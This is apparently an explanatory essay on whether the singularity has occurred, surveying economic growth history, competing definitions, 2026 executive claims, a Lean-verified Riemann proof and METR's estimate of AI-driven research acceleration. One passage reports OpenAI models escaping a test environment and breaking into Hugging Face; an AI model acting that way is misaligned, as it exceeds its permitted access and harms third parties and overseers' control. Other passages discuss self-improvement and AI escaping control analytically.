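Still, some economists think Bisson and Nordmann are partly right. In a paper revised in December 2016, William Nordhaus cites Robert Gordon's argument from that year that a decline in fundamental inventions may slow growth in the leading countries. Gordon found that American productivity rose fastest between about 1920 and 1970. That fits a great burst of change followed by a slowdown, but the burst comes after Shalizi's end date. In a study for Open Philanthropy, Roodman adds that earlier slowdowns each ended in a new burst of innovation,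 such as the European Enlightenment. A new burst could therefore follow even if Bisson's curve has flattened.

A character in Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005) gives a later date, 1969. That was when the first message passed between two computers on the network that became the internet, and the character argues that nobody beforehand could have predicted the world that followed. The scene is a joke about how hard it is to agree on whether the singularity has happened. The characters arguing about it in a simulated bar are people who have become computer programs and are crossing interstellar space in a probe the size of a drinks can.

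The real first message, in October 1969, was supposed to be "login", but the system crashed after two letters. Hardly anybody noticed at the time, which is odd for a break in human experience, though the consequences were certainly large. The character's test is also very easy to pass. Printing and antibiotics would pass it too, since nobody could have predicted the modern world from what people knew before them.

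### Farming, writing and language

Robin Hanson uses growth rates to find singularities. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he defines one as "an overwhelming departure from prior trends", followed by uneven and extremely rapid change. He counts at least two: the beginning of farming and the industrial revolution.

| Phase | Time that the economy took to double | Speed-up over the phase before |
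|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times |

Hanson estimates the first figure from population, because hunter-gatherers produced little beyond what they needed to live. He assumes their population rose from about 10,000 to 4 million in 2 million years, a 400-fold increase, or between eight and nine doublings. He also suggests two earlier phases, the growth of animal brains and the expansion of the universe, but calls them very speculative.

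*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits a sum of four exponential curves to 54 estimates of world output, with an average error of 1.8%. The best hyperbola has an average error of 10% and reaches infinity in 2004. The better fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because four exponentials have eight adjustable numbers (a size and a growth rate for each) and a hyperbola has at most three. Only two of the estimates are for dates before 10,000 BC, and Hanson admits in *Testing My Growth Model* that the data on foragers and early farmers are "pretty poor". Roodman, in a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, warns that any curve fits such data if we treat whatever it misses as error.

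*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* looks at thinking instead of output, and describes each earlier "intelligence explosion" as the appearance of a new kind of group that could think better than its members. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew larger. Language then let people pass on knowledge, so each generation didn't have to rediscover it. Later, writing, law and bureaucracy let groups coordinate over longer periods than any participant could. Agüera y Arcas, one of the paper's three authors, also reports Max Bennett's view that the singularity happened over the past several thousand years, as culture began to accumulate rapidly.

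These accounts disagree with Hanson's about which events mattered. He argues that fire, writing and computers did not change the basic rate of growth, while the 2026 paper treats writing as part of an explosion. Language is an even harder case because it probably arose long before farming, yet in Hanson's account the population doubled at the same slow rate throughout the hunter-gatherer era. Either language improved people's thinking without making the population grow much faster, or the data are too poor to show the change, and both may well be true.

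Calling these events explosions also stretches Good's term. In his argument, a more intelligent machine designs a still more intelligent one. There was feedback in the past, since language made later inventions such as writing possible. But writing came tens of thousands of years after language, and speakers of the first languages did not set out to design a better kind of group.

### Testing the list against Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

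Shalizi's six items are his own summary of what people expect of a singularity. Few of them are essential to the definitions by Good, Vinge and Kurzweil.

| Shalizi's item | Good | Vinge | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable growth | Not required | Central | Rapid growth is central, but he thinks he can predict much of it |
| Transformed human life | A result | A result | Central |
| End of the limits of space and time | Not required | Not required | Not required |
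| Fusion with machines | Not required | One of four routes | Expected |
| Inhuman information systems | Only if they surpass every person | Only if they exceed human intelligence | Expected, with far more than human intelligence |
| Drive to expand | Not required | Not required | Expected |

The industrial revolution clearly didn't produce an ultraintelligent machine as Good defined it. The most advanced calculating machines of 1918 did arithmetic, and no market could write a poem or prove a theorem. The industrial revolution also wasn't an intelligence explosion by his definition. Engineers did use machine tools to make better machine tools, but humans designed them, and human intelligence wasn't rising nearly as fast as the tools were improving.

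Vinge's definition comes closer, because one of his four routes is a large computer network that "wakes up" together with its users, and a market is at least a large network of people. But Vinge required the result to have greater than human intelligence, and Shalizi and Farrell both deny that markets are intelligent. One could disagree and treat a large company as a superhuman mind, since it can design an airliner and no employee could do that alone. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* makes a similar claim about the Sumerian accounting system, calling it "functionally more intelligent" than the scribe. On that reading, Vinge's condition was met thousands of years before the industrial revolution, so his definition still doesn't give Shalizi's date.

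Kurzweil's definition fits much better. Steam power, railways and factories changed human life deeply, and for most people irreversibly. Only his phrase "future period" rules them out by definition, and that seems a poor reason to exclude them. However, his estimate of the rate of progress makes the industrial revolution tiny. If the rate had always doubled every decade, all progress before the end of 1918 would add up to

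$$\frac{10}{\ln 2} \times 2^{-8.1} \approx 0.05$$

years, or less than three weeks, at the rate of the year 2000. Slower doubling in earlier centuries would raise the figure. But a measure that can shrink railways, vaccines and the telegraph to a few weeks' work probably isn't measuring how much people's lives changed.

The industrial revolution fits von Neumann's remark best, because human affairs did not continue in their old form. But von Neumann was born in 1903, long after it began, and decades later he still spoke of approaching a singularity.

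### Was it over by 1918?

Growth in output per person is a rough test of Shalizi's end date. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated world averages in 1990 dollars, adjusted for differences in prices between countries. He gave no world figure for 1918, so the comparison uses 1913 instead.

| Year | World output per person | Growth since the previous date (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1500 | \$570 | |
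| 1820 | \$670 | 0.05 |
| 1870 | \$870 | 0.5 |
| 1913 | \$1,530 | 1.3 |
| 1950 | \$2,110 | 0.9 |
| 1973 | \$4,090 | 2.9 |
| 2003 | \$6,520 | 1.6 |

Output per person grew 2.3-fold between 1820 and 1913, or 0.9% a year, and 4.3-fold over the next 90 years, or 1.6% a year. It grew fastest between 1950 and 1973. Growth in total output also sped up and then slowed. According to *Hyperbolic growth*, the world economy took 40 years to double up to 1900 and another 40 up to 1940. The next three doublings took 20, 15 and 20 years, with the last ending in 1995.

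So growth had departed from its old trend before 1918, but the largest increase came later. Growth then slowed, as we would expect if the singularity was "cancelled" in 1960, as Alexander puts it.

Hanson's models agree that 1918 was too early. In his sum of four exponentials, the industrial curve becomes the largest only in 1903. The version he prefers lets the old and new economies, $x$ and $y$, interact:

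$$Y = \left(x^a + y^a\right)^{1/a}$$

Here $Y$ is total output. Its growth rate is the average of the growth rates of $x$ and $y$, weighted by $x^a$ and $y^a$. Hanson's fit gives $a = 0.094$, which is so small that the weights shift very slowly. With his doubling times of 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry, the weight of industry is about 6% in 1750, 26% in 1918 and 50% in 2020. Shalizi considered the transition over by 1918, but on this model it was only about a quarter complete then. The model also implies that the world economy should double every 12 or 13 years by 2020, but it actually took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019, which is some reason to doubt the model's slow transition.

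Dependence on machines also grew mostly after 1918. Agüera y Arcas imagines an electromagnetic pulse weapon destroying the electronics of the United States. In 1924, when only half of American homes had electricity, this would not have been a catastrophe. Now it would stop the water pumps, transport and food supply, and huge numbers of people would die. If a change is irreversible once people can no longer survive without the new technology, 1918 is again too early.

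Shalizi could answer that the date marks when a new way of life existed, not when it had spread. By 1911 only about one British worker in twelve farmed, and Britain already had railways, telephones, a stock exchange and a large civil service. But this defence limits the singularity to a few countries, since about four-fifths of the world's people still lived in the countryside around 1920. It also conflicts with Shalizi's later writing. In *AI as Social Technology*, he and Farrell still say that the singularity began two centuries ago, but they describe AI as "another stage in the Long Industrial Revolution". If the process is still entering new stages, it was not over in 1918.

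### A name for many events

If a singularity is any large change that nobody foresaw, there are many past candidates. One reader of Nordmann's article proposed the pocket calculator, printed clothing and the glue in nappies. The subtitle of DeLong's *Þe Music to þe Zombie Dance of Human Society Changes Its Key* lists seven successive forms of society, from the ancient world through mass production to the algorithm, and any of the six changes between them could qualify.

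A word that fits many events can still be useful. Seismologists use "earthquake" for both faint tremors and shocks that destroy cities, and distinguish them by magnitude. Without a similar scale for singularities, saying that *the* singularity "already happened" means little more than that large changes have happened before.

Hanson's speed-up factors provide one such scale, and they rank farming (about 250) above industry (about 60) as a break in the growth rate. Growth within a lifetime gives the opposite ranking. A farming economy that doubles every 900 years grows by about 6% in 80 years, which nobody would notice among good and bad harvests. An industrial economy that doubles every 15 years grows 40-fold in that time, so industry was the first of these breaks that people could watch happening. The second scale seems more suitable for a term that means a break with human experience. It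 singles out the industrial revolution among past events, but it doesn't rule out a larger break later.

### Is the dispute only about words?

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because people disagree about what a word means. In an example he borrows from William James, a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, always facing him. The man goes round the squirrel if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means getting behind it. Once people agree on how the man and the squirrel moved and separate these two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

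Chalmers also suggests a test in which we ban the disputed word and ask the two sides to state their disagreement without it. If they can find a sentence they still disagree about, and that disagreement was part of the original dispute, they disagree about more than language. If they can't, the dispute was probably verbal. We should also ban close substitutes such as "the real turning point", which would restart the same argument.

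Shalizi and Vinge's disagreement about whether the singularity has happened seems to be entirely about what the word "singularity" means. Vinge has no reason to deny that industry and new institutions transformed human life before 1919, as Shalizi says, and Shalizi would agree that no machine at that time had greater than human intelligence. Most of the disagreement between Shalizi, DeLong and Bisson about the singularity's dates also seems to be about the word, because they accept much the same history and mark different points in it.

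Other disagreements would remain even if the word "singularity" were banned. Kurzweil says that technological progress has accelerated, and Nordmann denies it. They might first have to agree on a measure, such as child mortality, productivity or computing power, but whether progress has accelerated by that measure is a matter of fact. Hanson and Roodman disagree about whether growth accelerated in a few steps or along one curve, and better estimates of ancient populations could help to decide between them.

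The deepest remaining disagreement is about AI itself. Vinge thought that machines could become more intelligent than people and pursue their own ends. Farrell and Shalizi call it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making, and compare them to libraries, languages, markets and bureaucracies. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, which they wrote with Alison Gopnik and James Evans, also compares large models to the printing press. Because this is a claim about what AI systems are and will become, observing what they do when nobody directs them is much more relevant to it than the history of the nineteenth century.

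This is why one of Farrell's arguments fails. He writes that people who properly understand markets and bureaucracies will stop worrying about the singularity, because it has already happened. But the singularity that has happened is the industrial one, while the one people worry about involves machines with superhuman intelligence. His argument therefore amounts to saying that people needn't worry about superintelligence because their ancestors went through industrialisation. Farrell has a separate reason for calm, which is his view that language models aren't intelligent, but the claim that the singularity has already happened doesn't support that view.

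Chalmers accepts that verbal disputes sometimes matter in practice. Calling an act "torture" can change what people do about it, even if everybody agrees on what happened. The word "singularity" can have a similar effect. Applying it to a future machine draws attention to how AI might escape human control. Farrell would rather have researchers study how AI changes offices, markets and elections now, and he applies the word to the past partly to redirect their attention. That aim is reasonable, but researchers could study both subjects whatever they call them.

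People who use the word in the same way can also disagree about the facts. Hanson and Shalizi both call the industrial revolution a singularity. But Hanson thinks machines able to do most human work could make the economy double within weeks, while Shalizi expects a messy continuation of changes that began two centuries ago.

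## Is the singularity happening now?

Founders or heads of four leading AI companies said in 2025 and 2026 that the singularity had begun or was close. There is now fairly good evidence that AI is roughly doubling the pace of AI research at one of those companies. That falls short of most definitions of the singularity, because people still direct the research, no system is known to surpass people in nearly all intellectual work, and economic growth looks ordinary.

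### Who says so, and in what sense

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, announced in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (Fortune, 2025). He thought humanity was close to building superintelligence. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* (Faster, Please!) summarises the feedback loop he relied on, in which AI improves research, research produces better AI and robots, and these build the infrastructure for still more powerful AI. Altman called the AI self-improvement that existed in 2025 "larval".

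Thirteen months later, Altman was less cautious, saying on a podcast released on 25 July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity." *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (Zahn, 2026) reports that he said people used to discuss this moment at lunch "in a very not-serious way". Days before the podcast's release, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

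Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, quotes an objection from the analyst Brian Jackson, who said the models were still pursuing a task that people had set, and that OpenAI could shut them down. He would call an AI a singularity only if it set its own goals and sustained itself. None of the main definitions requires that, and Good hoped his machine would be docile. But Jackson is right that the attack does little to prove a singularity has happened. It is evidence of weak security and skill at hacking.

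Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, ended a Google event in May by saying that we were in the "foothills of the singularity". In *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, Albergotti (2026) quotes him explaining that the word, as he interprets it, "means the era that we're in". That definition makes it trivially true that the singularity is happening now. Hassabis was more specific in Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, where he described "soft self-improvement", in which AI agents that write code make engineers much more productive. He also admitted that he chose a provocative term to make governments and economists take the subject seriously.

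Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund on 17 October that "the singularity is here". *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) contains the text of the lecture, which relies on Vinge's definition. As evidence, Clark says that AI systems have begun to contribute to frontier science, for instance by proposing solutions to old mathematical problems, designing viruses from scratch and operating laboratory equipment. But Vinge was describing what happens when greater-than-human intelligence *drives* progress. Clark's examples show AI contributing to progress, and he expects science as a whole to speed up "in the coming years", so he is dating the singularity from its first signs.

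Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, wrote in July that we were in the singularity. According to El Cronista (2026), he welcomed people to it again on 22 November and added that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. The same day, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Wang expected forthcoming models, not existing ones, to automate AI research.

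According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, the psychologist Gary Marcus complained in the summer that none of the executives had defined the term. That is a fair criticism of Musk, though Clark later gave a definition. The executives all have a commercial interest in AI looking momentous. But so does Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most AI systems run on, and he dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up".

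### Can a singularity be gentle?

None of the main definitions requires a singularity to be sudden. Kurzweil described it as a period, and Christiano expects an intelligence explosion with a slow takeoff. So Altman can reasonably describe a singularity that unfolds over many years, though his version changes more than the speed.

It also removes the break with earlier experience. His essay describes wonders that soon become routine, and he found the world of 2025 "much less weird than it seems like it should be". People may adapt to every step and still end up living in a way their grandparents wouldn't recognise. That would be a break between the beginning and the end of the process, even if nobody noticed one in any particular year. Whether such a break is under way depends on where the process ends, which nobody can observe in 2026.

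Altman compared technological progress to a smooth curve that looks vertical looking ahead and flat looking back. An exponential curve looks like that from every point, so neither it nor Kurzweil's "knee" can be used to date the start of the singularity. If progress follows such a curve, Altman had no reason to say in July 2026 that "this is the moment".

Altman also used "event horizon" in an unusual way. Vinge's followers use it to mean the limit of prediction, but Altman wrote that humanity had already passed it and then predicted systems with novel insights in 2026 and robots that could do real-world tasks in 2027. The first forecast has probably come true, which is evidence that forecasting still works. He seems to have meant a point of no return, the other familiar property of a black hole's horizon. That would mean nobody can stop the process any more, but the training pauses of 2026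 showed that companies can at least interrupt it.

Altman's change of definition would be legitimate if he said what would count against his claim. Without that, as Quiroz-Gutierrez points out, people can treat each new capability as another sign that the transformation has arrived. If no outcome could count against the claim, it adds little to the observation that AI is improving quickly.

### Have mathematicians confirmed the Riemann proof?

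Musk's November post was a reply to a comment about a mathematical result. Two days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and many mathematicians considered it the most important unsolved problem in their field. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers greater than 1 is

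$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \dots$$

Mathematicians extend this function to the complex numbers. The hypothesis states that, apart from the well-understood zeros at the negative even numbers, every zero of the extended function occurs where the real part of $s$ is exactly 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, a standard formula for their number can be wrong by at most about 1.1 million.

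Mathematicians have confirmed the proof, but they don't yet understand it. Alpöge published it as code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Hindustan Times article *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he considered a written version unreadable, because the machine-generated draft ran to more than 250,000 pages.

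The code has 17 million lines. Lean guarantees that the code proves whatever statement it contains, but someone could still have coded the wrong statement or slipped in an extra assumption. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published one day after the announcement, describes how volunteers ruled this out:

- The statement already existed in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean, where number theorists had examined it.
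- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code is exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several separate checking programs, in different programming languages, accepted the proof. They worked from a plain export of it, so hidden malicious code could not have deceived them.

The two communities declared "full confidence" in the result. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also checked the code on his own computer. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The theorems also cover a more general hypothesis about a family of related functions, though not its broadest form.

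The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, but that doesn't suggest any doubt about this proof. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* describes the institute's rules, under which it considers awarding its million-dollar prize only once mathematicians generally accept a solution and at least two years have passed since a qualifying outlet published it. The lack of a complete explanation is a more serious gap. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported that nobody had supplied one by 25 November, and Alpöge himself warned that his account of the parts Claude worked out "might make zero sense".

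The result is still weak evidence of superintelligence. Alpöge began from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. One step of that proof doesn't work for whole numbers, and he says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Near the end, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me". The two seem to have worked as partners, with Claude stronger at some tasks. That would be extraordinary for any mathematician, but superintelligence has to far exceed the best humans in nearly all intellectual work.

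Mathematics may also be an unusually favourable field for AI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, notes that AI systems have gone from poor to better than the best humans within a few years wherever a computer can check their answers and give them thousands of rounds of practice. A computer can't check a lawyer's advice or a government's foreign policy in this way. Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics in this respect, which would make the proof more relevant to self-improvement than to intelligence in general.

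The proof surprised forecasters. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that some had expected the problem to stand until 2035, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested in October that people and AI might solve it by 2050. We would see such misses if a prediction horizon were getting closer, but also if experts were too cautious about one fast-moving field.

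Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, replied to Musk that superintelligence had apparently arrived before a car that can drive itself anywhere in any conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. The comparison somewhat understates the teenager's training, because a 17-year-old has already spent 17 years learning to see and move. He also said that robots cannot match what an untrained 8-year-old can do.

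This is a good reply to the claim that superintelligence is undeniable, at least if driving counts as partly intellectual work. It is a weaker argument against an intelligence explosion, since a system can design better software without being able to drive or load a dishwasher. Physical skills would matter much more if the explosion required new chip factories.

### Is AI improving itself?

In *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, argue that the singularity is not happening now. They explain that training fixes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, before anyone uses it. The model that attacked Hugging Face therefore learned nothing from the attack. To make it smarter, people would have to start another training run with new data and tens of thousands of chips.

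Riemer and Peter are right that a single model doesn't rewrite itself while running, but self-improvement can also happen from one model to the next. I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine improves on itself this way, by designing a better machine. Lineages of animals have likewise changed enormously, although no animal can edit its own genes. The important question is how much of the work on each new model earlier models do. Riemer and Peter make a better point when they argue that people still start and direct the whole process.

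They also object, much as Kelly did, that humans and machines don't share a single scale of intelligence. But an intelligence explosion depends on machines being good at AI research, not on a shared scale, and outsiders can try to measure how good they are.

The most thorough attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Its researchers also held about 15 interviews with staff and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

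METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes this as two years of progress in one. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change, and guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. If that guess is right, AI adds about 70% of the old pace and other causes add about 20%.

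This is much better evidence than a podcast remark, but it is less solid than the range suggests. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The 80% is a guess, and METR thinks that things other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, defended this in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details could help rivals speed up too. That may be a good reason, but the removal leaves outsiders unable to check the result.

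Staff who use Anthropic's most capable internal model say it makes them about 12 times as productive on average. Such self-reports are unreliable, and a company whose researchers were all 12 times as productive might be expected to progress more than twice as fast. But some of the gap between reported productivity and progress could be due to delay, because the model is new and its contributions will appear mainly in models that Anthropic has yet to finish.

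The amount of code gives another estimate. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Suppose that research output depends on code $c$ and on everything else $e$, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results, as

$$R = c^{\alpha} e^{1-\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is the importance of code. With eight times the code and no change in $e$, output rises by a factor of $8^{\alpha}$. That is 2 if $\alpha$ is one third and about 2.8 if it is one half. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried several models of this general kind. Kwa (2026) concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic produces. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much now as before 2025, though AI may simply write longer programs, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

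Even a true doubling doesn't show that improvement has become self-sustaining. If AI doubles the pace of research only once, ten years' worth of progress takes five. If the pace instead doubles again with every two years' worth of progress, measured at the old pace, each stretch takes half as long as the one before, as in Alexander's population example. The formula then reaches infinity after two years. A single doubling is consistent with both cases, and telling them apart requires evidence that the pace keeps rising.

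That evidence is thin. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that in September Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, and that a later figure of about 1.7 rose to METR's 1.9. But these are estimates of the same acceleration, revised as data on more models came in, not measurements of the pace on different dates. On the other side, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whom Noahpinion cites, find that each unit of progress in AI costs more than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic removed much of that analysis as well.

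The company and its evaluators agree that the loop still needs people. McCandlish interprets METR's report to mean that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in his 30 November essay that no AI can build its successor yet, but that one might be able to soon. So Hassabis's "soft self-improvement" is the most accurate of the executives' descriptions.

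### Is general capability rising faster?

An acceleration at Anthropic could reflect one company catching up or pulling ahead, so the whole industry is a better test. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in the field, combines the results of many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. Roughly speaking, the index gives each model a capability $C$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D$, and chooses these numbers so that a model's score is close to

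$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

where $a$ depends on the benchmark. Each extra point of capability multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. A straight line on the index therefore already means exponential improvement in those odds, and only an upward bend means that AI is improving faster than that.

AI progress has accelerated. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, including straight lines and hyperbolas, to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. People invented that method, so the acceleration is not in itself a sign that machines are improving machines.

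The more recent acceleration looks weaker outside Anthropic. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. One explanation is that earlier scores understated what Anthropic's models could do, in which case part of its apparent acceleration would not be real. Another is that rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Mowshowitz adds that anyone looking only at public models can argue that the pace hasn't changed, apart from a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model. The case for a continuing acceleration therefore depends on models that nobody outside the companies can test.

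### Nordhaus's tests of the economy

The economist William Nordhaus looked for a singularity in economic statistics. In "Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?", he asked whether rapid progress in computing could eventually speed up the growth of the whole economy, and what signs would appear beforehand.

On the side of consumers, the answer depends on whether they can replace other things with information. Let $S_I/S_O$ be the ratio of spending on information goods to spending on everything else, and $p_I/p_O$ the ratio of their prices. In a standard model,

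$$\frac{S_I}{S_O} = b\left(\frac{p_I}{p_O}\right)^{1-\sigma}$$

where $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution, measures how readily people switch to whatever becomes cheaper. Suppose that information gets 10% cheaper each year relative to everything else. If $\sigma$ is 1.5, the spending ratio rises by about 5% a year, and information would go from a tenth of all spending to half in about 42 years. The fast-growing sector would come to dominate the economy and pull up overall growth. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, the ratio *falls* by about 5% a year, because people spend what they save on things that computers haven't made cheaper, such as housing and nursing. Progress in computing could then continue forever without causing an economic singularity.

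On the side of producers, Nordhaus asked the same question about capital and labour. If machines can replace workers easily enough, capital's share of income rises towards 100% and the supply of workers no longer limits growth. If they can't, the remaining human tasks hold everything back. These are his main tests, with American figures mostly from 2025:

| Test | If a singularity were approaching | Recent figures |
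|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Output per hour grows faster and faster | Growth of 2% to 3% a year, close to the average of about 2% since 1947 and no faster than around 2000 |
| Capital's share of income | It rises towards 100% | About 46% of business income in late 2025, the highest since records began in 1947 |
| Information capital | It becomes a growing share of all capital | Investment in computers and software was about 4% of output and rising quickly |
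| Consumer spending | It shifts towards goods with rapidly falling prices | Housing and health care still take about a third |
| Wages | They grow faster and faster, since each worker has more capital to work with | Real hourly pay rose by about 1% |

Most of the tests failed in Nordhaus's data, which ended before the current boom in AI. The shares of capital and of information capital were moving in the right direction, but so slowly that a singularity would have been about a century or more away. Recent figures show much the same pattern, though investment is moving faster. Capital's share is also ambiguous evidence, because it had been rising since about 2000, long before AI could replace many workers. World output grew by a little over 3% in 2025, a rate at which it doubles in about 21 years, so the economy was not in a singularity that year.

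These tests are slow to react, however. Figures for 2025 cover a period before most of the systems in dispute existed. A technology's effects can also take decades to appear in economic statistics. Power stations began to sell electricity in the 1880s, but electricity did not greatly raise productivity in American factories until the 1920s, after owners had redesigned them around electric motors. The economist Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, argues that a technology usually has little effect until it becomes worth adopting, and then raises productivity quickly in one industry after another. If AI follows that pattern, smooth progress in AI would produce uneven growth, and we can infer little about the next ten years from the present calm. So Nordhaus's tests refute the claim that AI has already transformed the economy, but not the claim that AI has begun to improve itself.

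### Could people inside a singularity recognise it?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that people living through the singularity could tell it was happening. According to The Week, he compares them to an astronaut who crosses a black hole's event horizon without noticing, though there is no longer any way back. Bostrom sees only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems, because they don't keep learning as they work. He likens using one to working with a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day in the job.

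Bostrom's comparison with a black hole can be taken further, because an event horizon's exact position depends on the future as well as the present. If more matter falls in next week, the black hole will grow, and light that set off outwards today and would otherwise have escaped may not. So no measurement the astronaut makes now can settle whether the ship has crossed the horizon. Similarly, observers in 2026 can't settle whether that year is a point of no return in history, because the answer depends partly on what companies and governments do in 2027 and later.

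People seem to have been less blind to the industrial revolution. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, when British factories were already spinning cotton by water power, but he did not foresee the scale of the growth that followed. The term "industrial revolution" became standard in English only after the historian Arnold Toynbee's lectures of the early 1880s. But some people noticed the change much earlier. In 1799 the French diplomat Louis-Guillaume Otto wrote that an industrial revolution had begun in France, although Britain was well ahead, and Friedrich Engels used the phrase for England in 1845. So people can recognise a great change while living through it, but they find it hard to judge how large it will be, or even which country is leading it.

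People also remember correct claims about a new era more easily than false alarms. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity too cheap to meter, and many people believed that an atomic age would soon transform daily life. They had evidence, since nuclear reactors worked. An observer in 1954 could not easily have distinguished this situation from Otto's in 1799. Clark's list of scientific achievements shows that something important is happening in AI, but a similar list existed for atomic energy.

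Noah Smith raises another difficulty: an intelligence explosion may look no different from fast ordinary progress. In about three years, AI went from failing at simple sums to solving problems that no mathematician had been able to solve, yet few people call this an explosion. If people keep raising the standard as they get used to each advance, they could live through an explosion without recognizing it at any point.

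Choosing a measurement beforehand can reduce this problem. Anthropic's safety policy comes closest to doing so. Its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on its report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold.

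*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". According to a document dated one day earlier, the company's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met it. Both statements can be true, because the first relies partly on expectations about future models. Only the second is about a system that outsiders can use. The threshold marks a doubling of pace, which ordinary improvements in tools could also produce, so meeting it would not show that AI had started to improve itself without limit.

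## Does the singularity still lie ahead?

No system known in 2026 far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, so a singularity that requires superintelligence is still in the future, if it comes at all. The argument that people will build machines somewhat more intelligent than themselves is fairly strong, but the argument that an intelligence explosion will follow is weaker, because it depends on whether researchers improve faster than research gets harder. Most published forecasts are about human-level AI, which could arrive many years before a singularity, or after one has begun.

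### Chalmers's argument

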